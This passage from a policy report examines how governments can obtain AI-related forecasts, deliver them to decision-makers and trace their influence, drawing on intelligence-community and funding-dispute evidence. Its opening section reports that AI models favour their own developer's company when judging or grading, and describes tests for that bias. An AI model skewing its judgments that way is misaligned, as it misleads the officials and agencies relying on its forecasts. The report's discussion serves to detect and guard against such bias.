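An agency can test for this bias as the researchers did, by asking the same question many times, changing only the company's name, and comparing the average answers. If answers vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a three-point difference would reach two standard errors with about 90 runs of each version. Telling the model to be fair doesn't reliably remove the bias. When coding agents graded other models' work, that instruction removed it from Anthropic's agent but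 not from OpenAI's.

Using several companies' models helps less than it seems to, because the models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For people, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much as 2.1. These are older models, but newer ones may be no better in this respect, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even across companies.

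Choosing models for their differences can improve a combined forecast. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combinations used accurate models whose forecasts were less alike. xAI's Grok 4 contributed more than its accuracy alone would suggest. An agency can calculate the correlations between models from its own resolved questions and drop models that add nothing. Adding weak systems for variety is a mistake. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten.

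Dependence on AI developers is harder to avoid. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the AI forecasting company Mantic, note that the top systems still rely mainly on off-the-shelf models, so an agency that buys from a start-up may still depend on the developer, with another firm in between. The developer could learn from the questions what a regulator is planning. It could also replace the model, and the old model's accuracy record would not apply to the new one. There is no public sign that any company has altered a model to influence a government's forecasts, but an agency can limit the risk by keeping an unchanged, downloadable model on its own machines and comparing the commercial systems' forecasts with that model's.

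To detect a bias in favour of the AI industry as a whole, which changing company names can't reveal, the agency needs a human panel to answer a random sample of the questions it gives the AI systems, some about AI and some about other subjects. If the AI systems consistently forecast less harm than the panel, but only on questions about AI, either side could be wrong. The agency should then add questions that close within a year about AI incidents, and use the results to decide which forecasts to trust.

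## Getting forecasts to decision-makers

The best-documented failure to get forecasts to decision-makers is the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market. Staff with security clearances made about 190,000 forecasts on it between 2010 and 2020, but one person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence assessments ever cited it. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from the prediction polls in IARPA's ACE tournament into a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training course.

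### A market without an owner

IARPA launched the market together with the office that sets analytic standards for the Director of National Intelligence. IARPA funds research, so it needed another agency to take over the finished system and get its forecasts into intelligence reports. The National Intelligence Council accepted the job, then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their mandate, and no other agency came forward. Funding expired in 2020. Samotin and colleagues don't say who decided to let it expire, but no agency wanted to run the market, so it had nobody to defend its budget.

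Ciocca and colleagues call this gap between research and everyday use a "valley of death", a term from defence procurement. They add that some earlier forecasting programmes advanced the science without a particular user in mind, and that officials find the benefit of a better forecast harder to see than that of a stealth aircraft.

IARPA's *About Us* page still presents the tournament and the market as a success that launched the superforecasting industry. They did succeed as research into whether crowds could forecast world events, which was IARPA's aim, but nobody had the job of making officials read the results.

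### What 25 officials blamed

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose jobs had ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. The researchers began with five possible explanations for why the agencies neglected crowd forecasts, drawn from earlier studies of technology, risk and bureaucracy. They judged which explanations each person's answers supported. On average, a person's answers supported 1.8 of the five.

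| Explanation | Interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by citing the forecasts, and no office has the job of promoting them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers can't act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 12 (48%) | Few people know the platforms' record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time to learn a new system |
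| Opacity | 2 (8%) | People distrust methods they don't understand |

Several interviewees thought the forecasts threatened people's careers. A crowd forecast can give a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a manager's, and numerical forecasts leave a record of who was wrong. Philip Tetlock made a similar point at a conference, saying that eminent experts have little incentive to forecast in numbers because the best they can do is tie (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

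The £100 million retraining programme is worth funding at a 40% chance but not at 20%, because it needs a chance above one in three. One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on such differences, which may often be true. Another complained that forecasting tools made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". One former analyst ignored the market because "I truly did not know it was valuable at all".

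The first three explanations are clearly ahead of the last two, but with only 25 interviewees, the order of those three means little. The gap between 60% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose people who already knew about the platforms, that they tested explanations chosen in advance, and that they recorded opinions about causes rather than the causes themselves.

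The main question, how to turn new forecasting initiatives into permanent programmes, may also have influenced the answers by prompting people to talk about budgets and sponsors. The figure for opacity looks too low. When the researchers asked what information should accompany a forecast, most people wanted to know how the platform worked. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret probabilities without the reasoning behind them, but the researchers discuss this answer under lack of interest.

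The study's main recommendation is to find a senior "champion" who will ask for the forecasts. One interviewee suggested an under secretary, preferably one who controls money. Another thought that a few crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the president's regular intelligence summary, would make other offices want to use them too. Samotin and colleagues would give responsibility to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ideally to a new office for analytic tools that all the agencies share.

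Sixty percent of interviewees would also require analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Ciocca and colleagues found more support for a weaker rule, under which analysts have to explain their reasoning only if they disagree with the crowd. They seem to be reporting the same interviews, since some of the quotations match. The weaker rule seems more practical because it adds no work for analysts who agree with the crowd and still gives readers a useful explanation when analysts disagree.

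On average, the interviewees gave a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. RAND's platform has since closed, but the forecast period runs until about 2032.

### Two suppliers' accounts

In 2026, a former policy adviser at the British Treasury described how a numerical forecast can fail to reach a minister. The adviser led a Treasury team on the economic response to the war in Ukraine and now runs the Swift Centre. Officials who want a decision write a document called a submission, which is first checked by senior officials and the minister's private office, the civil servants who manage the minister's work. According to the adviser, they are likely to send a raw percentage back as too technical. If it reaches the minister, the adviser said, the minister probably won't know what to do with it, and some ministers couldn't read a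 graph properly.

Most of the people Ciocca and colleagues interviewed said they wanted percentages, which are less ambiguous than words. When the researchers asked what "moderately likely" meant, most answers ranged from 50% to 75%. But the interviewees worked in national security and many already knew about forecasting, so they aren't a good guide to the average minister. Even in this group, one person wanted percentages rounded to the nearest five points so that forecasts wouldn't look too precise.

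A submission can keep the number if it explains how the number bears on the decision. For example, a submission about the cheaper version of the retraining scheme, which has a lower threshold, might read, "This scheme is worth funding if the chance of heavy job losses is above one in five, and the panel puts it at one in four." A private office would find the number harder to cut because the recommendation depends on it.

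The former adviser thinks the most useful moment comes earlier, when two people in a meeting discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart and have to explain why. On this view, a better-reasoned memo is a success even if the final advice stays the same. This standard suits the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting workshops, because its clients can count a workshop as a success even if it changes no decisions.

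The founder of Cultivate Labs, which supplied the software for INFER and Cosmic Bazaar, gave another account the same year, during an argument over funding that began with the post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. Over 20 years, the founder's two companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. The founder reports that clients that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because the forecasts were too inaccurate or the software was inadequate. These problems make each other worse, since employees have little reason to forecast if managers ignore the results.

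According to the founder, leaders welcome a forecast that supports their plans and ignore one that would force them to admit a mistake or give up some control. The founder has seen organisations ignore very accurate forecasts of late product launches and budget overruns.

That record is less impressive than it sounds, because clients may give a supplier a polite reason for leaving, and an organisation that never uses its forecasts has no reason to complain when they are wrong. Cultivate Labs also now sells forecasts as part of a broader analysis, so it benefits if customers believe that accuracy is no longer the problem. Even so, both suppliers and most of the interviewees agree that the main obstacles lie inside the client's organisation. But they all like forecasting, and a minister who has looked at the evidence and rejected it might give a different explanation.

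Both suppliers also describe procurement as an obstacle. Cultivate Labs' founder says that a company needs former senior officials to introduce it to the people in Washington who control budgets, and that contracts then take months or prove impossible. The former Treasury adviser had interest from the Bank of England and from the team that trains 50,000 British policy officials, but couldn't find the money to keep going through six months of procurement. A department that expects to need forecasts at short notice should therefore have a contract in place beforehand.

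### Fitting forecasts into existing analysis

Cultivate Labs' remedy is to present forecasts as part of a narrative. Its founder argues that senior people think about a few plausible futures and what separates them, so a 63% forecast on a narrow question means little to them by itself. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a method that Cultivate Labs developed and RAND's platform used. The method breaks a broad issue into questions, so that analysts can study each forecast while senior officials look at the overall picture.

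RAND wanted the platform to become the world's leading crowd forecasting operation on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but it closed the following year despite better presentation.

RAND and Metaculus have since proposed a similar method, integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

1. Agree on the topic, the timetable and who will use the results.
2. Write scenarios and break them into drivers, such as how fast firms adopt AI, and then into signals, which are observable signs of each driver. Turn the signals into forecasting questions and keep those whose answers would be most useful.
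3. Arrange the questions on a map that links them to the drivers.
4. Use the forecasts to update the scenarios, and rethink the scenarios when a question has a surprising outcome.
5. Brief policymakers in time for their planning cycle, then repeat the process.

Much of this resembles Foretell's work in 2020, when its analysts broke scenarios into measurable trends. The last two steps put more emphasis on returning to the scenarios and delivering results when officials can use them.

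The fourth step is harder than it looks because the result depends on the analysts' own estimates. In Open Frontier, one of the British government's scenarios, downloadable AI models nearly match the best private ones. Suppose the signal is that a downloadable model tops a certain public ranking next year. Analysts think this has a 60% chance if the world is heading for Open Frontier and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the crowd gives the signal a 50% chance, that implies a two-in-three chance of Open Frontier, because ⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 30% = 50%. But if the analysts had said 40% instead of 30%, the same crowd forecast would imply only a one-in-two chance. The crowd's forecast will be scored, but nobody may ever check the analysts' figures. A department using this method should at least ask its forecasters for those figures too, and publish them.

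RAND's 2026 paper by Stebbins and colleagues is for analysts rather than ministers. It explains how forecasting can fit into techniques US intelligence analysts already use, including scenario planning and red teaming, in which a group argues from an opponent's point of view. This gives analysts a professional reason to use forecasts. As Samotin and colleagues note, the agencies' standards already require analysts to consider alternative explanations and express uncertainty clearly, and a crowd of forecasters that disagrees with a draft report can help with both.

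This is probably the easiest remedy to adopt because it needs no new office or powerful sponsor. But the number may reach only the analyst, who might then replace it with a word such as "likely", which in US intelligence covers anything from 55% to 80%.

### Agreeing in advance on what a number will trigger

Cultivate Labs' founder also wants research into ways for leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will change a decision. Leaders who commit before they see the forecast find it harder to accept only the convenient ones.

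Active Site's laboratory trial could be the basis for a trigger. About 5% of the novices who used AI completed all three core tasks. Suppose a health department wants compulsory checks on orders for synthetic genetic material if a repeat of the trial finds that 25% succeed. Hiring and training inspectors would take a year, so instead of waiting for the result, the department asks a panel every quarter how likely it is that novices using AI will reach 25% within the next year.

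Hiring the inspectors early costs £10 million, which is wasted if AI doesn't reach the threshold. The department estimates that if AI does reach it, a year without checks would do £100 million of expected harm. Early hiring is therefore worthwhile if the probability of AI reaching the threshold is above 10%, because that probability multiplied by £100 million then exceeds the £10 million cost.

Forecasts also vary at random. Suppose the panel's underlying view is 7%, but each quarterly figure varies independently around it with a standard deviation of three points. The chance that at least one of the year's four figures will exceed 10% is about 50%, but the chance that two in a row will is only about 7%. Waiting for a second figure takes three months, so the department should ask about the next 15 months instead of 12.

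The agreement might then say:

| What happens | What the department does |
|---|---|
| The forecast is below 5% | Asks again next quarter |
| The forecast is 5–10%, or above 10% for the first time | Drafts the rules and plans the recruitment |
| The forecast is above 10% for two quarters in a row | Hires inspectors, unless the minister refuses in writing within ten working days |
| A trial finds that 25% of novices succeed | Makes the checks compulsory |

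The trigger uses a forecast of what AI can do because acting on a forecast of harm could make the forecast wrong. Suppose the risk of an attack is 20% without new safeguards and 5% with them, and the government will introduce them if the panel's forecast exceeds 10%. Any forecast above 10% would then lower the risk to 5%, and any other forecast would leave it at 20%, so no forecast can be right. The health department avoids this problem because hiring inspectors doesn't change how well novices perform in a trial. A government that wants to use a forecast of harm should ask for the risk assuming no new safeguards.

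The rule lets the minister refuse because a forecast shouldn't make the decision alone. At the conference that Harvard Kennedy School describes, Juliette Kayyem, a disaster expert and former US homeland security official, wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision" and no further. The rule still makes the forecast harder to ignore, because the minister has to give reasons for refusing and hiring goes ahead if the minister does nothing.

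A panel that knows the threshold may be tempted to report 11% instead of 9% to get the inspectors hired. The department can reduce this risk by leaving the threshold out of the questionnaire and lodging the agreement with the national auditor until it takes the first action. It also needs to set aside the £10 million at the start, because otherwise reaching the threshold would only start another argument about money.

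There is little evidence yet for any of these remedies. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, a concept note from a group that wants to reform US foreign policy-making, acknowledges that forecasting may turn out to be a dead end for policy and calls for tests of how to build it into decisions. A department could start with a trigger for an inexpensive, reversible step, such as drafting rules, because leaders would have less reason to resist it.

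### Which barriers change when the subject is AI

Lack of interest should be a smaller problem. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive writes that leaders in AI are unusually keen on forecasts because they are used to numbers and face so much uncertainty. However, many of them run companies rather than ministries, and ministers who can't read graphs on other subjects won't find graphs about AI any easier. Interest will also fade if panels keep asking about benchmarks. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said at the conference where Kayyem spoke that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about, not with the academic literature.

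Analysts may also feel less threatened by crowd forecasts about AI than by those on traditional subjects such as Iran. A forecast about Iran competes with the judgment of people who have spent decades studying the country, while few departments have an established group of AI specialists. Forecasts about 2040 are also safer for the people who make them because nobody can prove them wrong for years, although that removes a reason to be careful.

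Officials probably have stronger doubts about the accuracy of AI forecasts than of geopolitical ones, and these doubts are partly justified. Supporters of geopolitical forecasting could cite the ACE tournament as evidence of accuracy, but panels forecasting AI have repeatedly underestimated technical progress.

AI forecasters could make opacity less of a problem because they can explain every answer at length. Their explanations can still hide a bias, however. They may also attract more interest, because the institute's chief executive has heard that decision-makers especially want forecasts that draw on confidential documents.

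Finding someone to take responsibility for a forecast will probably be more difficult. A forecast about clerical jobs matters to the departments for employment, education and finance, and each can reasonably expect another to pay for it. As one of the American interviewees said, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Every AI forecast therefore needs a named official who has asked for it and has the authority to act on it, even if several departments share the cost.

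## Tracing effects on policy

Forecasters often report that their work has "informed" a policy. That can mean that a minister dropped a plan because of a forecast, or that a few officials sat through a presentation. It helps to separate five levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

| Level | What document would show it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The forecast, with its date and definitions | No official has seen it |
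| Briefed to officials | Slides, an attendance list or a register of meetings | The officials ignored it |
| Cited in an official document | The document itself | The writers had already reached their conclusion |
| Used in a decision | A submission, impact assessment or budget case whose recommendation depends on the forecast | The decision would have been the same without it |
| Changed a decision | A note of what the official intended beforehand, and a record of what they did afterwards and why | The change was for the worse |

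Anyone can look up published forecasts and official citations, but the documents that would show whether a decision depended on a forecast are usually confidential. Some may be obtainable through freedom of information requests. An official may also hear a forecast in a meeting and act on it without citing it, so a search of public documents will miss some effects.

Hardly anyone keeps the record that the top level requires. After a decision, officials may believe they were already leaning that way, while the forecaster who briefed them may remember the meeting as decisive. A note of the officials' views, written before the briefing, would help settle who is right.

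### Forecasts in the International AI Safety Report

The British government pays for the International AI Safety Report, and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on its drafts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute alongside scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It says the forecasts were developed with the institute, which suggests closer contact than an ordinary citation would involve.

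To tell whether a forecast carries an argument or decorates it, a reader can delete it and see whether the conclusion still has support. These four appear in the section on what AI may be able to do by 2030:

| Forecast | Point it supports | If deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance that AI scores 55% on FrontierMath by 2027, and 75% by 2030 | Experts expect AI to keep getting better at solving problems | The claim about experts loses its main evidence |
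| Driverless vehicles will still be in limited use in 2030 | Adoption often lags behind capability | Examples from healthcare and small firms remain |
| AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 | AI's energy demands are large, but probably won't stop its growth before 2030 | Estimates of power demand and supply still support the point |
| A 20% chance (AI forecasting experts) or 8% (superforecasters) that six years of AI progress happens in two | Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research | The disagreement loses its only figures |

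The first and last forecasts support an argument. The FrontierMath forecast correctly predicted that progress would continue but greatly underestimated its speed. AI passed the score expected for 2030 in the year the report came out.

The 20% and 8% apparently come from METR's pilot with the institute, which had only 18 participants. Bengio and colleagues call it a pilot but don't give its size beside the figures. They add that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Since the experts started at 20%, the 18% must be the estimate of either the superforecasters or both groups combined, but Bengio and colleagues don't specify which. An official could easily mistake these figures for the settled views of experts and superforecasters in general.

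The driverless vehicle forecast uses the word "limited" without giving a number. In LEAP's 2025 surveys, the median expert expected driverless cars to make 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, a share that a transport ministry might not consider limited.

None of the four forecasts appears in the executive summary or in the section's list of key points. Both rely on trends and a range of possible futures, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. The OECD's four scenarios cover the same range, and Bengio and colleagues treat all four as plausible, with little expert consensus on which is most likely. LEAP's first survey asked about similar scenarios, but its answers would have been a poor source of probabilities because the institute initially reported the vote shares for that question as chances.

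The section on biological weapons gives no panel's probability, although the institute had published its forecasting study on how AI would affect the risk of epidemics months earlier. Bengio and colleagues report that a model had already outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology work, but conclude that the effect on overall risk remains very uncertain. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the study, informally reviewed the report, so someone involved probably knew of the forecast. The writers may have thought a small panel's guess too weak to include. But the forecast addressed the gap they described, and they could have included it with that caveat.

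The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so it can't by itself show that a government used a forecast. The next step would be to trace its contents into national documents. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* lists a slowdown or plateau in AI progress before 2030 as one possibility. This shows that the range of possible futures reached a national government, but a range doesn't give the likelihood of each one.

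British official documents vary in how they use forecasts. The Government Office for Science's 2023 paper cited a Metaculus question about AGI but didn't give the date users predicted, so the citation was decorative. The office's 2026 scenarios cited none of the main forecasting groups.

A proper count would cover many more texts, including US congressional hearings, reports from the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office, UK select committee reports, the EU's AI Code of Practice and the OECD's full scenario study. Searchers should use full names, since "LEAP" and "good judgment" are also ordinary words. They should also record who cites the forecast, because a committee report that recommends a law based on a forecast is much stronger evidence of influence on policy than a witness mentioning Metaculus at a hearing, which shows only that the committee heard about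 it.

The strongest citations would contain a number that the policy depends on. For example, a budget office might adjust the growth rate in its projection to match a panel's forecast, or a code of practice might set a safety threshold where forecasters expect the risk to rise sharply.

### The institute's claims

The Forecasting Research Institute claims more influence than public citations show. In a reply to the post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, its chief executive wrote that the institute has advised senior US national security officials, informed research at important US and UK agencies, and informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as their models become more capable. The institute can't publish most of the details.

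The claims about influence on government differ in how close they come to a policy decision. Presentations to the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and DSIT are briefings. A forecast that informs an agency's research may appear in its analysis, but that is still some way from a decision. The institute also reports that senior people in US national security took an interest in its work on ForecastBench after it showed that AI forecasts might soon match those of the best humans. That is evidence of interest in a new tool, but it doesn't show that a forecast affected a security decision.

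The chief executive's most ambitious claim is that the institute's work has probably affected important decisions about safeguards. The reply says that tracking AI's effect on biological and cyber risk is a goal of AI companies, governments and the EU's code, and that the institute has worked with "the relevant actors". If the work did affect these decisions, it would reach the highest level for at least some of them. But the reply doesn't separate companies' decisions from governments' decisions, and a company's choice to add a safeguard isn't public policy.

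The best public example of a forecasting tournament influencing a decision comes from philanthropy. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters expected most existing AI benchmarks to become too easy within a few years. The results also showed that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving later asked researchers to propose better benchmarks. The institute says it was told that the tournament helped inspire this request, and the funder's public description of the request cites the tournament.

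This is good evidence that someone used a forecast in a decision, because the funder cites the work in its own document. The forecast was also useful despite being inaccurate, since progress was even faster than the forecasters expected, which strengthened the case for new benchmarks. But the funder already supported the institute and could act without a minister, a finance ministry or a legislature, so the example is little evidence of whether forecasts can affect decisions despite the obstacles inside a government. There is also no public record of what the funder would have done without the tournament.

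### The 2026 dispute over funding

The post that prompted the reply came from a forecaster who had ranked first on the prediction market site Manifold for about a year, so calling forecasting useless went against the forecaster's own reputation. The forecaster estimates that funders linked to effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year on Metaculus. The forecaster argues that this much spending should have produced clear cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision, and that there are hardly any.

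The author compares this record with other charitable spending. Campaigners can point to hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages, and a malaria charity can point to about 200,000 lives saved. The author argues that donors can reasonably make risky bets in the hope of a few huge successes, but should stop if the successes don't come. The author thinks forecasting still gets funded because it is fun and has become part of the movement's culture, and that its supporters began with a tool and went looking for problems to solve with it.

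Most of those who replied accept part of this. The head of the Swift Centre corrects the claim that it had received millions in funding, saying it earns most of its income from clients. But the head agrees that forecasting as a whole has probably received too much money, and that most of it wrongly went to platforms and research instead of helping decision-makers. At the time, the Swift Centre was advising an unnamed British minister's team on a central part of its policy, and its head was about to start a secondment with an influential decision-making committee, also unnamed.

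A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, thinks it is too early to judge. The superforecaster also thinks small gains in accuracy are probably not worth paying for, because no important institution would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. While investigating a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, the superforecaster found that almost everyone interviewed valued the process of choosing questions, exposing disagreements and breaking arguments into parts, and saw good forecasts as a side effect.

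Another commenter, a forecaster at the Swift Centre, cites *AI 2027* as a tangible result, saying that it changed public debate and that they think the US vice-president read it. Even if the vice-president did read it, that doesn't show that he acted on it. *AI 2027* is also a detailed story by a few authors, so its success doesn't show that governments need panels.

The institute's chief executive shares several of the author's concerns and admits to being unsure whether forecasting will have enough impact. In reply, the chief executive mainly argues that critics should compare the institute with think tanks and with research groups that publish data, such as Epoch AI. The benefits of these organisations are also spread thinly and hard to measure. The chief executive adds that governments and foundations are spending billions on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction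 of that on finding out whose expectations to trust.

The post's author wasn't persuaded, and offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the confidential cases. The author also asked the institute to estimate how much money each decision involved and how far the forecast had changed it. Another critic argued more broadly that saying a forecast informed a policy doesn't show whether the effect was good. One commenter suggested that the institute's advice might have made companies' safety policies worse, because superforecasters tend to give low estimates of the risk of human extinction. The chief executive answered that the advice has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists broadly agree.

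Coefficient Giving, the main funder, had already announced in a February 2026 update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March. One commenter put its 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI, so the closure doesn't mean that it has accepted the author's case. The author welcomed the closure but still expected at least $5 million a year in forecasting grants. Governments that use free panels such as LEAP have reason to watch this funding, because foundations pay for most of that work.

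### What each side has shown

Supporters of forecasting struggle to produce a public case in which a forecast improved a government's decision. That matters given how much has been spent, but such cases may still exist, since government decisions often leave no public trace. The institute has shown that serious readers cite and request its work. It may also have excellent private evidence, but outsiders can't assess it.

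The lack of a public document proving that forecasting panels on AI have changed an important government decision is only weak evidence that they haven't. As a rough calculation, suppose a neutral reader starts with a 50% chance that the panels have changed at least one such decision, and that if they have, there is perhaps a 30% chance that a public document would prove it by now. Finding no such document lowers the reader's estimate to 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5), or about 41%.

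The institute also says it has informed important decisions. If it would say this with 95% probability when a forecast had changed a decision, and with 70% probability when officials had only listened with interest, its statement raises the estimate to 49%, almost where it began. These inputs are guesses, but the estimate will change little overall as long as governments are secretive and forecasters are likely to describe their work favourably whether or not it changed a decision.

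The institute shows its case studies mainly to its funders, who judge how valuable the work was. The funders know more than the critics, but they chose to pay for the work, so their approval isn't an independent check. An auditor with a security clearance could read the same files, interview the officials and publish a short verdict on each claim, without revealing the policy or the agency. Outsiders would learn a good deal from a verdict such as "three briefings, one use in a decision, no evidence of a change".

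The dispute also concerns a different choice from the one a government faces. Donors have to decide whether $100 million would do more good elsewhere, such as in malaria prevention, while a department has to decide whether one forecast is worth its price. The £100 million retraining programme described earlier would lose £40 million on average if the true chance of success were 20%. A £60,000 panel that could reveal this would break even if it had a 0.15% chance of leading the department to cancel such a programme. Staff time would raise the chance required, and a misleading forecast could cause a loss. Still, the department could be right to buy its forecast even if the author is right about the donors' $100 million.

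### A test that would settle more

The simplest way to test whether a forecast affected a decision is to keep a decision log. Before officials see the forecast, they write down which option they favour, how probable they think the event is, and what probability would change their choice. They answer the same questions after reading it, and staff later add the final decision and the outcome. This takes a few minutes per decision and would provide the record that is missing for the top level of evidence.

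A log alone can't prove that the forecast caused a change. Officials might change their minds after reading a newspaper, or because someone asked them to think about the question twice. To rule out these explanations, a government could randomise which teams receive a forecast before deciding. All teams would fill in the log and get an ordinary briefing with the same background facts. Half would also get the panel's probability and reasons before the decision, and the rest would get them afterwards. Because every team would eventually see the forecast, the trial should be easier to approve.

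The trial's forecasts have to cover questions specific to each decision, because teams in the comparison group could look up LEAP's public results. Teams working on the same policy should be in the same group, because they talk to each other.

A trial would need to cover many decisions. Suppose 10% of teams change their preferred option without a forecast and 25% do with one. The trial would need about 100 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 40% changed their option with a forecast, about 32 in each group would be enough. Few governments make 200 major decisions about AI in a year, so the trial would have to include smaller ones, such as which research grants to fund or which companies to inspect first. AI forecasters could supply that many forecasts cheaply, and a human panel could answer a sample of the questions.

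Comparing the officials' probabilities is more sensitive than counting changed choices. If a forecast moved the average probability by half a standard deviation, the trial would need about 63 teams per group. If officials' earlier answers had a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers would cut this to about 32. But officials may repeat the panel's number on a form without letting it affect what they do, so the trial should record both their probabilities and their choices.

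The log also helps show whether forecasts improve decisions. If an official lowers a probability estimate from 50% to 20% after seeing a forecast, the official's Brier score will improve if the event doesn't happen and worsen if it does. The average change over many decisions would show whether the forecasts made officials more accurate. For spending decisions, the government could also compare how much money the two groups saved or wasted. Most of the questions would have to close within a year or two, so the trial couldn't measure how useful forecasts about 2040 are.

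A third group could make its own forecasts in a workshop, without seeing a panel's answer. This would test whether most of the benefit comes from the process, as Founders Pledge's interviewees and the Swift Centre claim. If the workshop group improved as much as the group that received a forecast, a department could spend its money on training instead of panels. If neither group did better than the one with only a briefing, the author's argument would be much stronger.

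A researcher with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, wrote in a reply to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that they know of at least two large institutions that want forecasts. The researcher is also planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect real-world decisions. Governments may be able to copy the trial's method.

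Coefficient Giving could run a similar trial sooner than most governments. Its grantmakers often give probabilities for the results of their grants, so it already has part of the log. It could give grantmakers an outside panel's forecasts in a random half of its grant investigations and publish how often the forecasts changed whether a grant was made or how large it was. A government department could begin with the log, which needs no comparison group, and ask its auditor to publish how many forecasts the department bought and how many decisions changed.
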